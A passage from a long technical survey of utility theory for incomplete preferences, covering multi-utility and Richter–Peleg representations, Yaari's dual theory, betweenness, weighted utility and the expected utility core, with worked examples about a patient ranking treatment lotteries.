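By the same argument, n old and n new drugs require n functions. Candeal gives an infinite version of the pattern as an example of a preference with no finite representation. This infinite pattern fits inside the triangle, and a closed preference can contain it if the agent also ranks the limits of the two sequences as continuity requires. The lotteries can all lie on one line along which none dominates another, so a dominance axiom would not exclude the pattern.

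In 1941, Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined a similar number, the dimension of a partial order. It is the smallest number of complete orders such that one option ranks above another in the partial order exactly when it does in all the complete orders. A partial order is a preorder with no indifference between different options, and any preorder becomes one if equally good options are treated as a single option. The drugs have dimension three. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets*, note that for a countable set of options, the dimension equals the size of the smallest multi-utility representation.

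For uncountable sets the two numbers can differ. Suppose a patient always prefers the treatment with the higher chance of a full recovery, and considers the chance of a partial recovery only to break ties. Her preference is one complete order, so its dimension is one, but no single function represents it. For every t from 0 up to but not including 1, she prefers "b with probability t, otherwise m" to "b with probability t, otherwise w". A representing function would have to give the first a higher value than the second, leaving a gap between them, and the gaps for different values of t would not overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many gaps and only countably many rational numbers. Hack and colleagues point out that even a countable set of functions cannot represent such an order. The patient's preference satisfies independence,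 so no such representation exists because continuity fails.

Candeal's main theorem deals with this case by adding a separability condition. A partial order has a finite multi-utility representation exactly when finitely many complete orders produce it and a countable set of reference options separates the options in those orders. Here too, checking the condition requires knowing the whole preference.

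Minguzzi's version of Levin's theorem gives a countable set of continuous functions that represents closed preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Preorders in general have no such limit. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) shows that, for any uncountable set, some preorder on a large enough space of options cannot be represented by as many functions as the set has elements.

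### Functions that respect strict preference

The function u_z, like some of the expected utilities in the sets of Dubra and colleagues, can be a poor guide to choice because it gives z the same value as everything better than z. Aumann's one-way utility avoids this by giving strictly better options higher values and equally good options the same value. Economists call any function that does so, whether or not it is an expected utility, a Richter–Peleg function, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg.

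Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, prove that a preorder has a multi-utility representation consisting only of Richter–Peleg functions exactly when it has at least one Richter–Peleg function. Given such a function f and any multi-utility representation V, replacing each v in V with the functions v + αf, for all positive rational α, gives a representation of the same preorder that consists only of Richter–Peleg functions. If p is better than q, then v(p) ≥ v(q) and f(p) > f(q), so every new function gives p a strictly higher value. If p is not at least as good as q, then v(p) < v(q) for some v in V, and v + αf still gives p a lower value than q when α is small enough.

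A suitable f can always be built from a countable representation by rescaling its functions to a common range and adding them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. For the two-criterion agent, f = V₁ + V₂ is enough. The two original functions are then replaced by an infinite set, which consists of V₁ + α(V₁ + V₂) and V₂ + α(V₁ + V₂) for every positive rational α.

No finite set of continuous Richter–Peleg functions can represent this agent's preferences. If one did, every strict preference would still hold after a small enough change in the lotteries. But the agent strictly prefers m to B(0.4) and does not rank m against B(α) when α is slightly above 0.4. Alcantud and colleagues use Schmeidler's theorem to prove a general result for connected spaces, which include the lotteries over any finite set of outcomes. On such a space, a preference that has some strict comparisons and is represented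 by a finite set of continuous Richter–Peleg functions must be complete. This result does not rule out the compact sets of functions that Evren uses, because he does not require the weak preference to be closed.

Some preorders have no Richter–Peleg function. One example is the preference of the patient who looks first at the chance of a full recovery. That preference is complete, so a Richter–Peleg function for it would be an ordinary utility function, and it has none. Gorno and Monteiro (2021, revised 2026) discuss a test for preorders in *Existence of Richter-Peleg representation for general preferences*. A set of options is increasing if it contains everything at least as good as any of its members. A Richter–Peleg function exists exactly when there is a countable list of increasing sets such that, whenever x is better than y, some set on the list contains x but not y. One such function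 gives an option 1/2 if it belongs to the first set, adds 1/4 if it belongs to the second, and so on.

Their own theorem also covers relations that are not transitive, provided they are strongly acyclic, meaning that any chain of "at least as good as" comparisons that returns to its starting point contains only indifferences. For countably many options, this condition is enough, so an analyst with a finite list of answers that meets it can always find one function that agrees with all of them. As with Aumann's one-way utility, though, she cannot recover the preference from that function.

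Gorno and Monteiro also prove that if a preorder has a Richter–Peleg function, then for any set of available options it has one whose maximisers on that set are exactly the unbeaten options. The function has to depend on the set, as Raz's example shows. If the original legal career and the musical career are both maximisers, the function must give them equal values. If the improved legal career replaces the original, the function must give the improved career the same value as the musical one. No single Richter–Peleg function can do both, because it must also give the improved legal career a higher value than the original.

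Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, represent any continuous reflexive relation on a compact metric space, transitive or not, by a collection of sets of continuous functions. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in at least one of the sets gives it at least as high a value. Hara and colleagues use coalitions with a similar structure, but they assume independence, so their functions are expected utilities.

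### A cone without lotteries

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, tries to recover the geometry of the cone without probabilities. The construction starts from any set of options and a list of comparisons between them. It then forms whole-number combinations of options, such as 2[a] − 3[b]. Replacing a with b is written as [b] − [a]. This difference is favourable if b is at least as good as a, and the sums of favourable differences form a cone. Aryal then treats equally good options as one and allows fractional amounts. As under independence, the functions in the dual cone are the agent's utility functions, but here they are linear on the combinations of options.

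The construction requires neither independence nor continuity, and Aryal proves that it recovers the original ranking when there are finitely many options. The functions u_z extend this result to infinite sets, since each belongs to the dual cone. But the ledger contains no comparisons between options beyond those transitivity implies. Aryal proves that [y] − [x] is in the cone exactly when a chain of the given comparisons leads from x to y.

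This is because the ledger lists each mixture as a separate option. Suppose the analyst enters the comparison of B(0.5) with m. Under independence, this would also determine how the two rank when each is mixed equally with w. In the ledger it does not, because the entry for 0.5m + 0.5w is unconnected to the entries for m and w. Since every option has its own entry, requiring a function on the ledger to be linear adds no restriction, and the function can give the options any numbers that respect the ranking.

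Aryal also claims that the ledger allows the sizes of improvements to be compared, but it does so only in trivial cases. The step from a to b counts as at least as large as the step from c to d only if b is at least as good as d and c is at least as good as a, or if b is at least as good as a and c is at least as good as d. In *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, Pivato (2012) studies richer comparisons by starting from a ranking of changes. Such a ranking already contains information about the strength of preferences, unlike the ranking of options from which Aryal's ledger starts.

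Some of Aryal's other claims are mistaken. If an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, Aryal expects the cycle to appear in the ledger as a nonzero element with a multiple equal to zero. But chains connect each of the three options to the others in both directions, so the construction treats them as equally good and the agent's strict preferences are lost. Aryal also allows αx₁ + βx₂, with α and β positive, as a utility for someone who ranks bundles of two goods by the amount of the first and uses the second only to break ties. Such a person prefers one unit of the first good to half a unit of it plus any amount of the second, but the function gives the second bundle a higher value when that amount is large enough.

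In another example, an agent ranks one bundle of two goods above another when it contains at least as much of both. Aryal derives the usual weighted sums for this agent by keeping only the continuous functions that are linear in the quantities. This restriction excludes the smaller of the two quantities, which is also continuous and respects the ranking. For lotteries, keeping only functions that are linear in the probabilities leaves only expected utilities. For the two-criterion agent, this leaves only V₂ and its rescalings, which rank every pair.

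## Weaker substitution axioms that restore part of the construction, 1979 to 2026

Expected utilities are too narrow a class to represent the two-criterion agent, but if the functions can take any form, the analyst has to examine every lottery separately. Several theorists have looked for a class in between by weakening independence instead of dropping it. Each of their axioms still lets the analyst replace some parts of some mixtures, and the representation she can build depends on which replacements the axiom allows.

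### Averaging payments instead of probabilities

In 1987 Menahem Yaari kept the form of the independence axiom but applied it to a different kind of mixture of monetary lotteries. For example, one lottery might pay £100 or nothing with equal probability, and another a sure £40. Their ordinary even mixture pays £100 with probability 0.25, £40 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Yaari instead orders each lottery's payments from worst to best and averages the two lotteries' payments at each rank. The worse halves pay nothing and £40, which average £20, and the better halves pay £100 and £40, which average £70, so his mixture pays £20 or £70 with equal probability.

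Yaari's dual independence axiom states that if p is at least as good as q, then averaging each of them with r in the same proportions preserves the ranking. He kept the other standard axioms, including completeness. The value of a lottery is then

∫ f(G(t)) dt

where G(t) is the probability of receiving more than t. The Experimental Economics Center (2006), which sets out the theorem, describes f as continuous and nondecreasing. Because f changes the probabilities and leaves the sums of money alone, economists call it a distortion function.

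An analyst can build f much like a utility function, but with the roles of outcomes and probabilities swapped. Suppose a person is indifferent between a 70 per cent chance of £100 and a sure £60, and between a 20 per cent chance of £100 and a sure £10. Then f(0.7) = 0.6 and f(0.2) = 0.1. A third lottery pays £100 with probability 0.2, £40 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. It is the rank-by-rank average of the first two lotteries, with weight 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Dual independence lets the analyst replace the first with £60 and the second with £10, so the third lottery is exactly as good as a sure 0.4 × £60 + 0.6 × £10, or £30.

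If all probabilities are multiples of 0.1, nine calibrations are enough for lotteries over any sums of money. Expected utility theory, by contrast, needs one calibration for each outcome between the best and the worst, whatever the probabilities.

A person who fits Yaari's theory can make the Allais choices. If f(0.8) = 0.7, she prefers a sure £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, which is worth £2,800 to her. If f(0.25) = 0.2 and f(0.2) = 0.16, she prefers a 20 per cent chance of £4,000, worth £640, to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000, worth £600. But doubling every payment in a lottery must double its value to her, even if the sums are large enough to change her life.

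### Hedging and comonotonic independence

The same axiom can be stated for investments, whose payments depend on the state of the world. Two investments are comonotonic if, whenever one pays more in state A than in state B, the other pays at least as much in A as in B. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) treats averaging by rank and averaging comonotonic investments as equivalent, as long as only the probabilities of the payments matter to the investor, and so covers both versions with one set of axioms.

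The restriction to comonotonic investments excludes hedging. Suppose X pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads and Y pays £100 if it lands tails. An investor with f(0.5) = 0.4 values each at £40 and is indifferent between them. Half of X and half of Y together pay £50 for certain, which she values at £50, while two halves of X are still worth only £40 to her. Replacing one half of X with half of Y therefore makes her better off, although X and Y are equally good on their own. Comonotonic independence requires her to be indifferent to such a replacement only when X, Y and the rest of the portfolio are all comonotonic with one another, so that neither X nor Y offers a better hedge.

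Chew and Wakker state a related axiom that does not involve averaging payments. If two gambles pay the same in some state, changing that common payment does not affect which gamble is preferred, provided that the states have the same order by payment in all the gambles involved. The axiom permits rank-dependent utility, which distorts probabilities as Yaari's theory does but also applies a utility function to the payments.

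The restricted axiom does not clearly describe people's choices better than full independence does. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994) compared the two experimentally in *Comonotonic Independence*. They expected the restricted axiom to do better, as it does in the classic counterexamples to expected utility, but it did not do so over their more general set of choices. They concluded that rank-dependent theories needed to identify the situations in which rank matters.

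### Sets of distortion functions

Maccheroni (2004), in *Yaari's dual theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the dual theory to incomplete preferences. A set of distortion functions replaces the set of utilities, and p is at least as good as q exactly when p's value is at least as high as q's under every distortion function in the set.

The cone construction carries over because its main step requires only that mixing preserves the ranking. If probabilities are multiples of 0.1, each lottery can be written as a list of ten payments from worst to best, one for each tenth of the probability. When dual independence holds in both directions, the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the direction of the difference between their lists. The preferred directions again form a cone, and its dual gives the permitted weights on the ten ranks. These weights determine the distortion functions.

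Suppose a person finds a 70 per cent chance of £100 at least as good as £50 and no better than £65, and a 20 per cent chance of £100 at least as good as £5 and no better than £15. She ranks neither lottery against the sums in between. The earlier lottery, with its weights of 0.4 and 0.6, must then be at least as good as £23 and no better than £35. The analyst can infer this £12 range even though the person has not compared that lottery with anything and has no exact calibration to substitute.

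Maccheroni's theorem also covers many of the rules that economists use to rank risks or income distributions without specifying one person's tastes. One is second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks p above q when everyone who likes money and dislikes risk would prefer p. *(U,V)-ordering and a duality theorem for risk aversion and Lorenz-type orderings* (Giovagnoli and Wynn, 2011) recalls that this rule is equivalent to the Lorenz ordering, which compares how much the poorest tenth of a population receives, how much the poorest fifth receives, and so on. For example, an even chance of £40 or £60 ranks above an even chance of £30 or £70, because the worse half pays more and the average is the same. A sure £40 is unranked against the £30 or £70 lottery, because its worse half pays more but its average is lower.

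This rule has both an expected multi-utility representation and a representation by distortion functions, so it satisfies both ordinary independence and dual independence. Among complete preferences that favour more money, only ranking by average payment satisfies both axioms. Giving up completeness therefore allows preferences that satisfy both but are not risk neutral.

None of this applies to a patient whose outcomes are w, m and b, because Yaari's axiom requires averaging outcomes, and a partial and a full recovery have no average. An analyst needs an axiom about ordinary probability mixtures for her case.

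### Betweenness

Friedman and Savage mistook a condition called betweenness for a sufficient replacement for independence. Under betweenness, if p is better than q, every mixture of the two ranks strictly between them, and if p and q are equally good, every mixture of them is as good as either. An analyst may therefore replace p with an equally good q inside a mixture when the rest of the mixture is also as good as p, but not when the rest is something else, such as no improvement.

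Betweenness keeps the sets of equally good lotteries flat but not necessarily parallel, and Eddie Dekel showed in 1986 what kind of function represents complete preferences that satisfy it. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives the formula in a convenient scale. For three outcomes, the value of p is the number v that solves

u(m, v) p_m + p_b = v

The utility of m now depends on v, the value of the lottery that contains it. Economists call this implicit expected utility because v appears on both sides of the equation. At each level v, the equation describes a straight line through B(v). If u(m, v) is the same for every v, the lines are parallel and the formula reduces to expected utility.

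Akita (2024) shortened Dekel's argument in *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* by using the separation theorem, which was also used to derive utilities from a cone. Under betweenness, the lotteries better than p and the lotteries worse than p each form a convex set. A flat surface separates the two sets, and its coefficients are the utilities at p's level.

The analyst has to find a curve of utilities for m instead of a single number. In the triangle, every line of equally good lotteries runs from a benchmark lottery to one of the other two sides. With probabilities in multiples of 0.1, those sides contain 19 lotteries besides w and b, and calibrating each one gives a line. The other 36 non-benchmark lotteries lie on or between these lines. For example, for the patient who ranks lotteries by V₁, calibrating 0.7m + 0.3w and 0.8m + 0.2w gives values of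 0.389 and 0.429. The value of 0.4m + 0.2b + 0.4w must lie between them, and under V₁ it is 0.417. So 19 calibrations give good bounds for all 55 non-benchmark lotteries, each of which would have to be calibrated separately without betweenness.

Stronger assumptions reduce the curve to a few numbers. In Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, an outcome better than the lottery as a whole contributes only part of its advantage. If its utility is u and the lottery's value is v, it counts as v + (u − v)/(1 + β), where β describes the person's attitude to disappointment. With β = 1, an operation with even odds has a value of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The same β applies to every outcome, so n outcomes require n − 1 numbers, one more than expected utility requires.

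### Betweenness without completeness

Chambers and colleagues define betweenness for incomplete preferences as the condition that, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)q is at least as good as q. So a patient would accept either every move from q toward p, partial or full, or none of them. The lotteries at least as good as q therefore form a set of rays from q, cut off by the sides of the triangle. The directions of these rays can vary with q, which independence would not allow.

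According to Chambers and colleagues, Zvi Safra showed in an unpublished 2014 manuscript that a set of betweenness functions represents such preferences. Safra also found that the same representation holds when a weaker dominance requirement replaces transitivity. The two-criterion agent has such a representation because V₁ and V₂ both satisfy betweenness.

With three outcomes, a representation like Safra's greatly reduces the number of questions. When every function V in the set is scaled so that V(B(α)) = α, the lotteries that V values equally with a non-benchmark lottery q lie on a straight line through q and the benchmark B(V(q)), so V(q) alone determines the line. All such lines lie between the two that pass through the benchmarks for q's lowest and highest values. A lottery p is at least as good as q exactly when it lies on or above both outer lines.

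For the two-criterion agent, 0.5m + 0.5w has a lowest value of 0.2 and a highest value of 0.3. The lines from it to B(0.2) and B(0.3) have slopes 2/3 and 3/2. The lottery 0.3m + 0.15b + 0.55w lies above both lines, so the agent prefers it, even though its range of values, 0.270 to 0.326, overlaps the first lottery's range. The analyst can infer this preference without asking about the pair. If probabilities are in whole percentage points, she has to find 10,100 values, two for each of the 5,050 lotteries that are not benchmarks. Without betweenness, she might have to ask about most of the 13 million pairs of lotteries.

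That is still too many for any real patient, and the method of outer lines does not extend to four outcomes. In that case, lotteries with the same value form a plane, but a lottery and one benchmark determine only a line, and many planes contain that line.

### Weighted utility and exchange rates

Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed a stronger axiom in 1979, called weak substitution. If p and q are equally good, independence allows q to replace p in a mixture at the same probability. Weak substitution allows the probability to be adjusted, as long as the adjustment does not depend on the rest of the mixture. For every α there is a β such that, for every r, αp + (1−α)r is as good as βq + (1−β)r.

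The resulting theory is weighted utility, the class to which V₁ belongs. Each outcome x has a utility u(x) and a positive weight k(x), and the value of a lottery is

V(p) = Σ p(x)k(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)k(x)

Write K(p) for the sum in the denominator, which is the average weight of p. The formula then gives the exchange rate between p and q:

β/(1−β) = [K(p)/K(q)] × α/(1−α)

For the patient who uses V₁, m is exactly as good as B(0.5), but m has a weight of 1.5, while every benchmark lottery has an average weight of 1. In an even mixture of m and w, the odds on m are 1 to 1, so replacing m with B(0.5) requires odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.6. The even mixture is therefore as good as 0.6B(0.5) + 0.4w, which is B(0.3).

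An analyst needs two calibrations for each middle outcome, because she has to learn its utility and its weight. Set the utilities of w and b to 0 and 1 and both of their weights to 1, which Lin shows leaves a unique u and k. If the patient finds m exactly as good as B(0.5), then u(m) = 0.5. If she also finds the even mixture of m and w exactly as good as B(0.3), then

0.5k(m) / (k(m) + 1) = 0.3

and k(m) = 1.5. These two answers determine the value of every lottery in the triangle. Ten outcomes need 16 calibrations, twice as many as under independence, and the number no longer depends on how finely the analyst divides the probabilities.

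One more answer tests the theory, which predicts that the even mixture of m and b is as good as B(0.7). A patient who answers 0.75 does not fit the theory. Dominance also limits the weight k(m). Near w, a small probability of m must not be worth more than the same probability of b, so k(m)u(m) must be at most 1. Near b, dominance requires k(m)[1 − u(m)] to be at most 1. With u(m) = 0.5, k(m) can be at most 2, so the even mixture of m and w can be worth at most 1/3.

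A weight below 1 produces the Allais choices. If u(m) = 0.85 and k(m) = 0.5, the patient prefers the certain drug to an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success. But a 25 per cent chance of m has a value of only about 0.12, so she prefers a 20 per cent chance of b. The axiom requires the exchange rate to be the same whatever else is in the mixture, which is more a convenient assumption than an obvious requirement of rationality. An analyst who relies on it should ask some test questions.

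### Sets of utilities and weights

Chew and MacCrimmon's axiom starts from a pair of equally good lotteries, which an agent with incomplete preferences may not have. In a 2014 doctoral dissertation, Nan Zhou therefore replaced independence with an analogue of weak substitution for incomplete preferences, and Karni and Zhou (2021) developed the theory further in *Weighted utility theory with incomplete preferences*. A set of pairs (u, k) represents the preference, and p is at least as good as q exactly when p's weighted utility is at least as high as q's under every pair. The two-criterion agent fits this form, with u(m) = 0.5 and k(m) = 1.5 in one pair, and u(m) = 0.4 and k(m) = 1 in the other.

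In this theory, preferences can be incomplete for two reasons. Chambers and colleagues describe having several utility functions as incompleteness of tastes, and having several weight functions as incompleteness of perception. Karni and Zhou also give representations for agents with only one kind of incompleteness, and apply the theory to portfolio choice.

If the agent has several utilities but only one weight function, the cone method works again after a change of probabilities. The change replaces each lottery p with a lottery p* that gives outcome x the probability p(x)k(x)/K(p). The weighted utility of p is the expected utility of p*, so the ranking of these adjusted lotteries satisfies independence. If m has a weight of 1.5 and a utility between 0.4 and 0.5, for example, the even mixture of m and w has values from 0.24 to 0.30. The analyst can work out the weight from the two lower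 limits, 0.4 and 0.24, or from the two upper limits, 0.5 and 0.30. Both calculations give 1.5. If they disagreed, one weight function would not be enough.

Suppose instead that an agent has one utility function and several weights, with u(m) = 0.5 and possible weights of 1 and 1.5. The agent finds m exactly as good as B(0.5), and an analyst who calibrated only the certain outcomes would think the agent's preferences complete. But the even mixture of m and w has a value of 0.25 under one weight and 0.30 under the other, so the agent does not rank it against B(0.27). No single exchange rate holds between m and B(0.5), so Chew and MacCrimmon's axiom fails even though the agent is exactly indifferent between the two.

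### A separate cone for each benchmark

When both utilities and weights vary, no single change of probabilities restores independence. An analyst can still use a cone if she compares lotteries with one benchmark at a time. Under a pair (u, k), p is at least as good as B(α) when its weighted utility is at least α. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

Σ p(x)k(x)[u(x) − α] ≥ 0

For a fixed α this inequality is linear in the probabilities. In the triangle it becomes

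[k(m)u(m) + (1 − k(m))α] p_m + p_b ≥ α

The number in square brackets is the utility of m at level α in Dekel's formula. For the two-criterion agent and B(0.3), the two pairs give

0.6p_m + p_b ≥ 0.3

0.4p_m + p_b ≥ 0.3

A lottery is at least as good as B(0.3) exactly when it satisfies both.

The analyst can therefore repeat the earlier construction with B(α) held fixed:

1. She records which lotteries are at least as good as B(α), and which ones B(α) is at least as good as.
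2. She takes the differences p − B(α) for the better lotteries and B(α) − q for the worse ones. Every sum of these differences with nonnegative coefficients is also an improvement from B(α), if it leads to a lottery.
3. She finds the utilities of the middle outcomes that make all the recorded differences nonnegative. These are the permitted utilities at level α.

Suppose the agent finds 0.75m + 0.25w at least as good as B(0.3), and B(0.3) at least as good as 0.5m + 0.5w. The permitted utilities of m at this level then range from 0.4 to 0.6, and these two comparisons determine how B(0.3) compares with every lottery in the triangle. The lottery 0.3m + 0.2b + 0.5w is better than B(0.3), because its expected utility at this level ranges from 0.32 to 0.38. The lottery 0.2m + 0.2b + 0.6w is unranked against B(0.3), because its expected utility ranges from 0.28 to 0.32, which includes values both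 below and above 0.3.

These utilities apply only to comparisons with B(0.3). The table gives the utility of m at other levels.

| Benchmark | Utility of m from V₁ | Utility of m from V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| B(0.1) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B(0.3) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B(0.5) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B(0.7) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B(0.9) | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The analyst who earlier predicted every value from the answers about m went wrong because she used V₁'s utility at B(0.5) for every benchmark.

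For an agent who satisfies only betweenness, the levels are largely unrelated, so the analyst has to question the agent about each one. Weighted utility links the levels because, under every pair (u, k), the utility of m changes at a constant rate as α rises. If this utility is at most 0.7 at B(0.1) and at most 0.5 at B(0.5), it is at most 0.6 at B(0.3), halfway between. The two-criterion agent reaches this limit. Answers at a few benchmarks therefore give limits at all the benchmarks between them.

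Each comparison with a benchmark is a linear inequality in two unknowns, k(m)u(m) and k(m). The statement that 0.75m + 0.25w is at least as good as B(0.3), for example, means that k(m)u(m) − 0.3k(m) ≥ 0.1. The analyst can combine the inequalities from all levels and plot the permitted pairs as one region of the plane, much as she plotted the permitted utilities of two outcomes under independence.

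### Values that go together

Comparisons with benchmarks give each lottery's lowest and highest values, but they do not show which values come from the same function. This did not matter with three outcomes, because a lottery's range fixed the outer lines through it. With four outcomes (w, m₁, m₂ and b), two agents can agree on every comparison with a benchmark and still have different preferences.

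Suppose that one patient has two utility functions and another patient has the same two and a third, all with weights of 1.

| | u(m₁) | u(m₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Both patients | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both patients | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second patient only | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The third function's value for a lottery is never below the first function's or above the second's. Each lottery therefore has the same lowest and highest value for both patients, so they rank every lottery against every benchmark in the same way. But they differ on the following two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of m₂ or w, and the second gives m₁ with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.15 and w with probability 0.35. The first two functions give the first lottery 0.35 and 0.45, and the second lottery 0.30 and 0.40, so the first patient prefers the first lottery. The third function gives the first lottery 0.35 and the second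 0.40, so the second patient does not rank the two.

No number of further questions about benchmarks would separate these patients. The analyst has to compare the two lotteries directly. Because both patients satisfy independence, that one comparison also settles every pair with a parallel difference. If the weights are unknown, it settles less. The condition that p has at least as high a weighted utility as q is

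[Σ p(x)k(x)u(x)] [Σ q(x)k(x)] ≥ [Σ q(x)k(x)u(x)] [Σ p(x)k(x)]

The products of unknowns cancel when there are three outcomes, leaving a linear inequality, but they generally remain when there are four. The permitted utilities and weights then need not form a convex region, so the analyst cannot rely on Farkas's lemma to find everything that follows from her list. She can still test whether a particular pair (u, k) fits all the answers.

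Lin found a similar division in a problem where a person's preferences are complete but vary from one occasion to the next. An analyst sees how often the person chooses each lottery and tries to work out how often each preference occurs. Under weighted utility, this is always possible with three prizes but not with four or more. The analyst can learn how the slopes of the person's indifference surfaces vary at any one lottery, but she also needs to know which slopes at different lotteries belong to the same preference. She can always find this out under Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, but not always for general betweenness preferences. Lin's results concern frequencies of choice, so they do not carry over directly to incomplete preferences, but the missing information is of the same kind.

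### A one-way axiom that gives back independence

An apparently mild way to weaken independence is to keep only one direction of it. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, did this for gambles whose probabilities are unknown. Under his dominance independence axiom, if f is at least as good as g, and h is at least as good as i, then αf + (1−α)h is at least as good as αg + (1−α)i. Mixing f and g with the same gamble therefore preserves their ranking, but removing a common part may not.

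For a transitive and continuous preference, however, the other direction follows. The argument works for lotteries as well as gambles. Suppose that βp + (1−β)r is at least as good as βq + (1−β)r, for some β between 0 and 1. Mix both sides with p, giving p a weight of β/(1+β). Then go back to the original comparison and mix both sides with q in the same way. The worse side of the first new comparison is the same lottery as the better side of the second, since both equal

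[βp + βq + (1−β)r]/(1+β)

By transitivity, the two comparisons combine into one of the same form as the original, but with the weight on p and q raised from β to 2β/(1+β). Repeating this step from a weight of 1/2 gives 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, and so on towards 1. By continuity, p is at least as good as q.

The axiom is therefore weaker than independence only for agents who violate transitivity. Faro's agents may do so. They act like someone who consults several experts and tolerates a small loss according to the less reliable ones. Under Faro's axioms, f is at least as good as g exactly when

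E_π[u(f)] + c(π) ≥ E_π[u(g)]

for every probability distribution π over the states, where c(π) is the largest expected loss that the agent accepts under π. If c takes only the values zero and infinity, the agent ignores some distributions and requires all the others to agree. This is the model that Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, and Faro proves that it is the only case in which the preference satisfies transitivity or independence.

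Two losses that an agent would accept separately can add up to a loss it would not accept. In one of Faro's examples there are two states, π is the probability of the first, and c(π) = (π − 1/2)². Let x pay 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, let y pay 1/4 in both, and let z pay nothing in the first and 3/8 in the second. The agent finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z. But if the second state is certain, x pays 3/8 less than z, and the agent accepts a loss of at most c(0) = 1/4. So the agent does not find x at least as good as z. It does not find z at least as good as x either, so it leaves the pair unranked.

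No multi-utility representation can describe such an intransitive agent. Faro proves that an agent whose preferences are also complete must be transitive and maximise expected utility. The two-criterion agent is transitive and violates independence, so she must also violate Faro's axiom.

### Mixing with sure payments

Other axioms for unknown probabilities restrict what the common part of a mixture can be. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced certainty independence in 1989, which limits the common part to a sure payment because a sure payment offers no hedge. Mixing two gambles with the same sure payment preserves their ranking, and so does removing it. Chambers and colleagues apply this axiom to incomplete preferences and split it into two parts: adding the same sure sum to both gambles preserves their ranking, and so does multiplying all their payments by the same positive number.

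With two states, this restores much of the construction. The gamble (1, 0) pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. Any gamble that pays more in the first state is a multiple of (1, 0) plus a sure sum. If the agent finds (0, 1.5) at least as good as (1, 0), then doubling both and adding 3 implies that she finds (3, 6) at least as good as (5, 3). The sets of gambles she finds at least as good as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) therefore determine her whole preference, apart from the effects of any limits on the possible sums. With three or more states, there are infinitely many basic gambles, because their middle payments can differ in relative size.

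*Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) still uses comonotonic independence for gambles of this kind. In its model, some events have known probabilities and others do not. Together with monotonicity, continuity and related conditions, the axiom characterizes agents who follow Yaari's dual theory whenever the probabilities are known. A single function represents each of these preferences, so the theorem applies only to agents who rank every pair of gambles.

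Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, by contrast keep independence in full and weaken both completeness and transitivity. As when Hara and colleagues dropped transitivity, a single cone of improvements still describes the agent's preferences over the whole space, but the cone need not be convex. They also study a weak form of transitivity, under which a sure outcome x is at least as good as a sure outcome y whenever x is at least as good as some gamble and that gamble is at least as good as y. This keeps the limits on a gamble's value consistent, but it makes the cone convex only within certain two-dimensional slices.

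## The part of a preference that still obeys independence, 2004 to 2026

Every weakened axiom requires the agent to accept certain substitutions in all lotteries, including ones the analyst has never asked about. An analyst can instead leave independence unchanged and look for the comparisons that already satisfy it. The two-criterion agent prefers m to B(0.2), and still does whatever third lottery the analyst mixes into both. The agent also prefers m to B(0.3), but mixing can remove this preference. If b makes up 90 per cent of both mixtures, the comparison is between 0.1m + 0.9b and B(0.93). The first is worth 0.929 under V₁ and 0.94 under V₂, while the second is worth 0.93 under both, so the agent does not rank them.

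The expected utility core consists of the comparisons that hold under every mixture. The core ranks p at least as high as q when the agent finds αp + (1−α)r at least as good as αq + (1−α)r for every lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1. Because α can equal 1, the agent's own preference includes every comparison in the core.

Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci introduced a relation of this kind in 2004, for gambles with unknown probabilities. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio first studied it for lotteries in 2009. In *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci showed how to calculate it from a formula for the agent's preferences.

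### Why every closed preference has a core with utilities

Take any closed preorder, complete or not. Its core has the following properties:

1. It is reflexive and transitive. Reflexivity is immediate. If the core ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as s, then any mixture of p with r is at least as good as the same mixture of q, which is at least as good as the same mixture of s.
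2. It is closed. Suppose that the core ranks pₙ at least as high as qₙ for every n, and that the two sequences approach p and q. For any α and r, the mixtures of pₙ and qₙ with r approach those of p and q. Since the agent's preference is closed, it ranks the limiting mixtures in the same way.
3. It satisfies independence. Suppose that the core ranks p at least as high as q, and mix both with r, giving p and q the weight λ. To test the new pair, mix it with any s. The result on p's side is α[λp + (1−λ)r] + (1−α)s, which equals αλp + (1−αλ)t for some lottery t made from r and s alone. The same t appears on q's side, so the original core comparison already covers this case. The converse, removing a common part, follows from transitivity and continuity by the argument that restored full independence from Faro's one-way axiom.
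4. It is the largest part of the preference that satisfies independence. If some other part satisfies independence and ranks p at least as high as q, it ranks all their mixtures in the same way. The agent therefore does too, so the comparison belongs to the core.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state this result for complete preferences, but the argument does not depend on completeness. The core meets all the conditions of the cone method, so it has an expected multi-utility representation when there are finitely many outcomes. For lotteries over a bounded range of money, it has one by the theorem of Dubra and colleagues.

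### Local utilities

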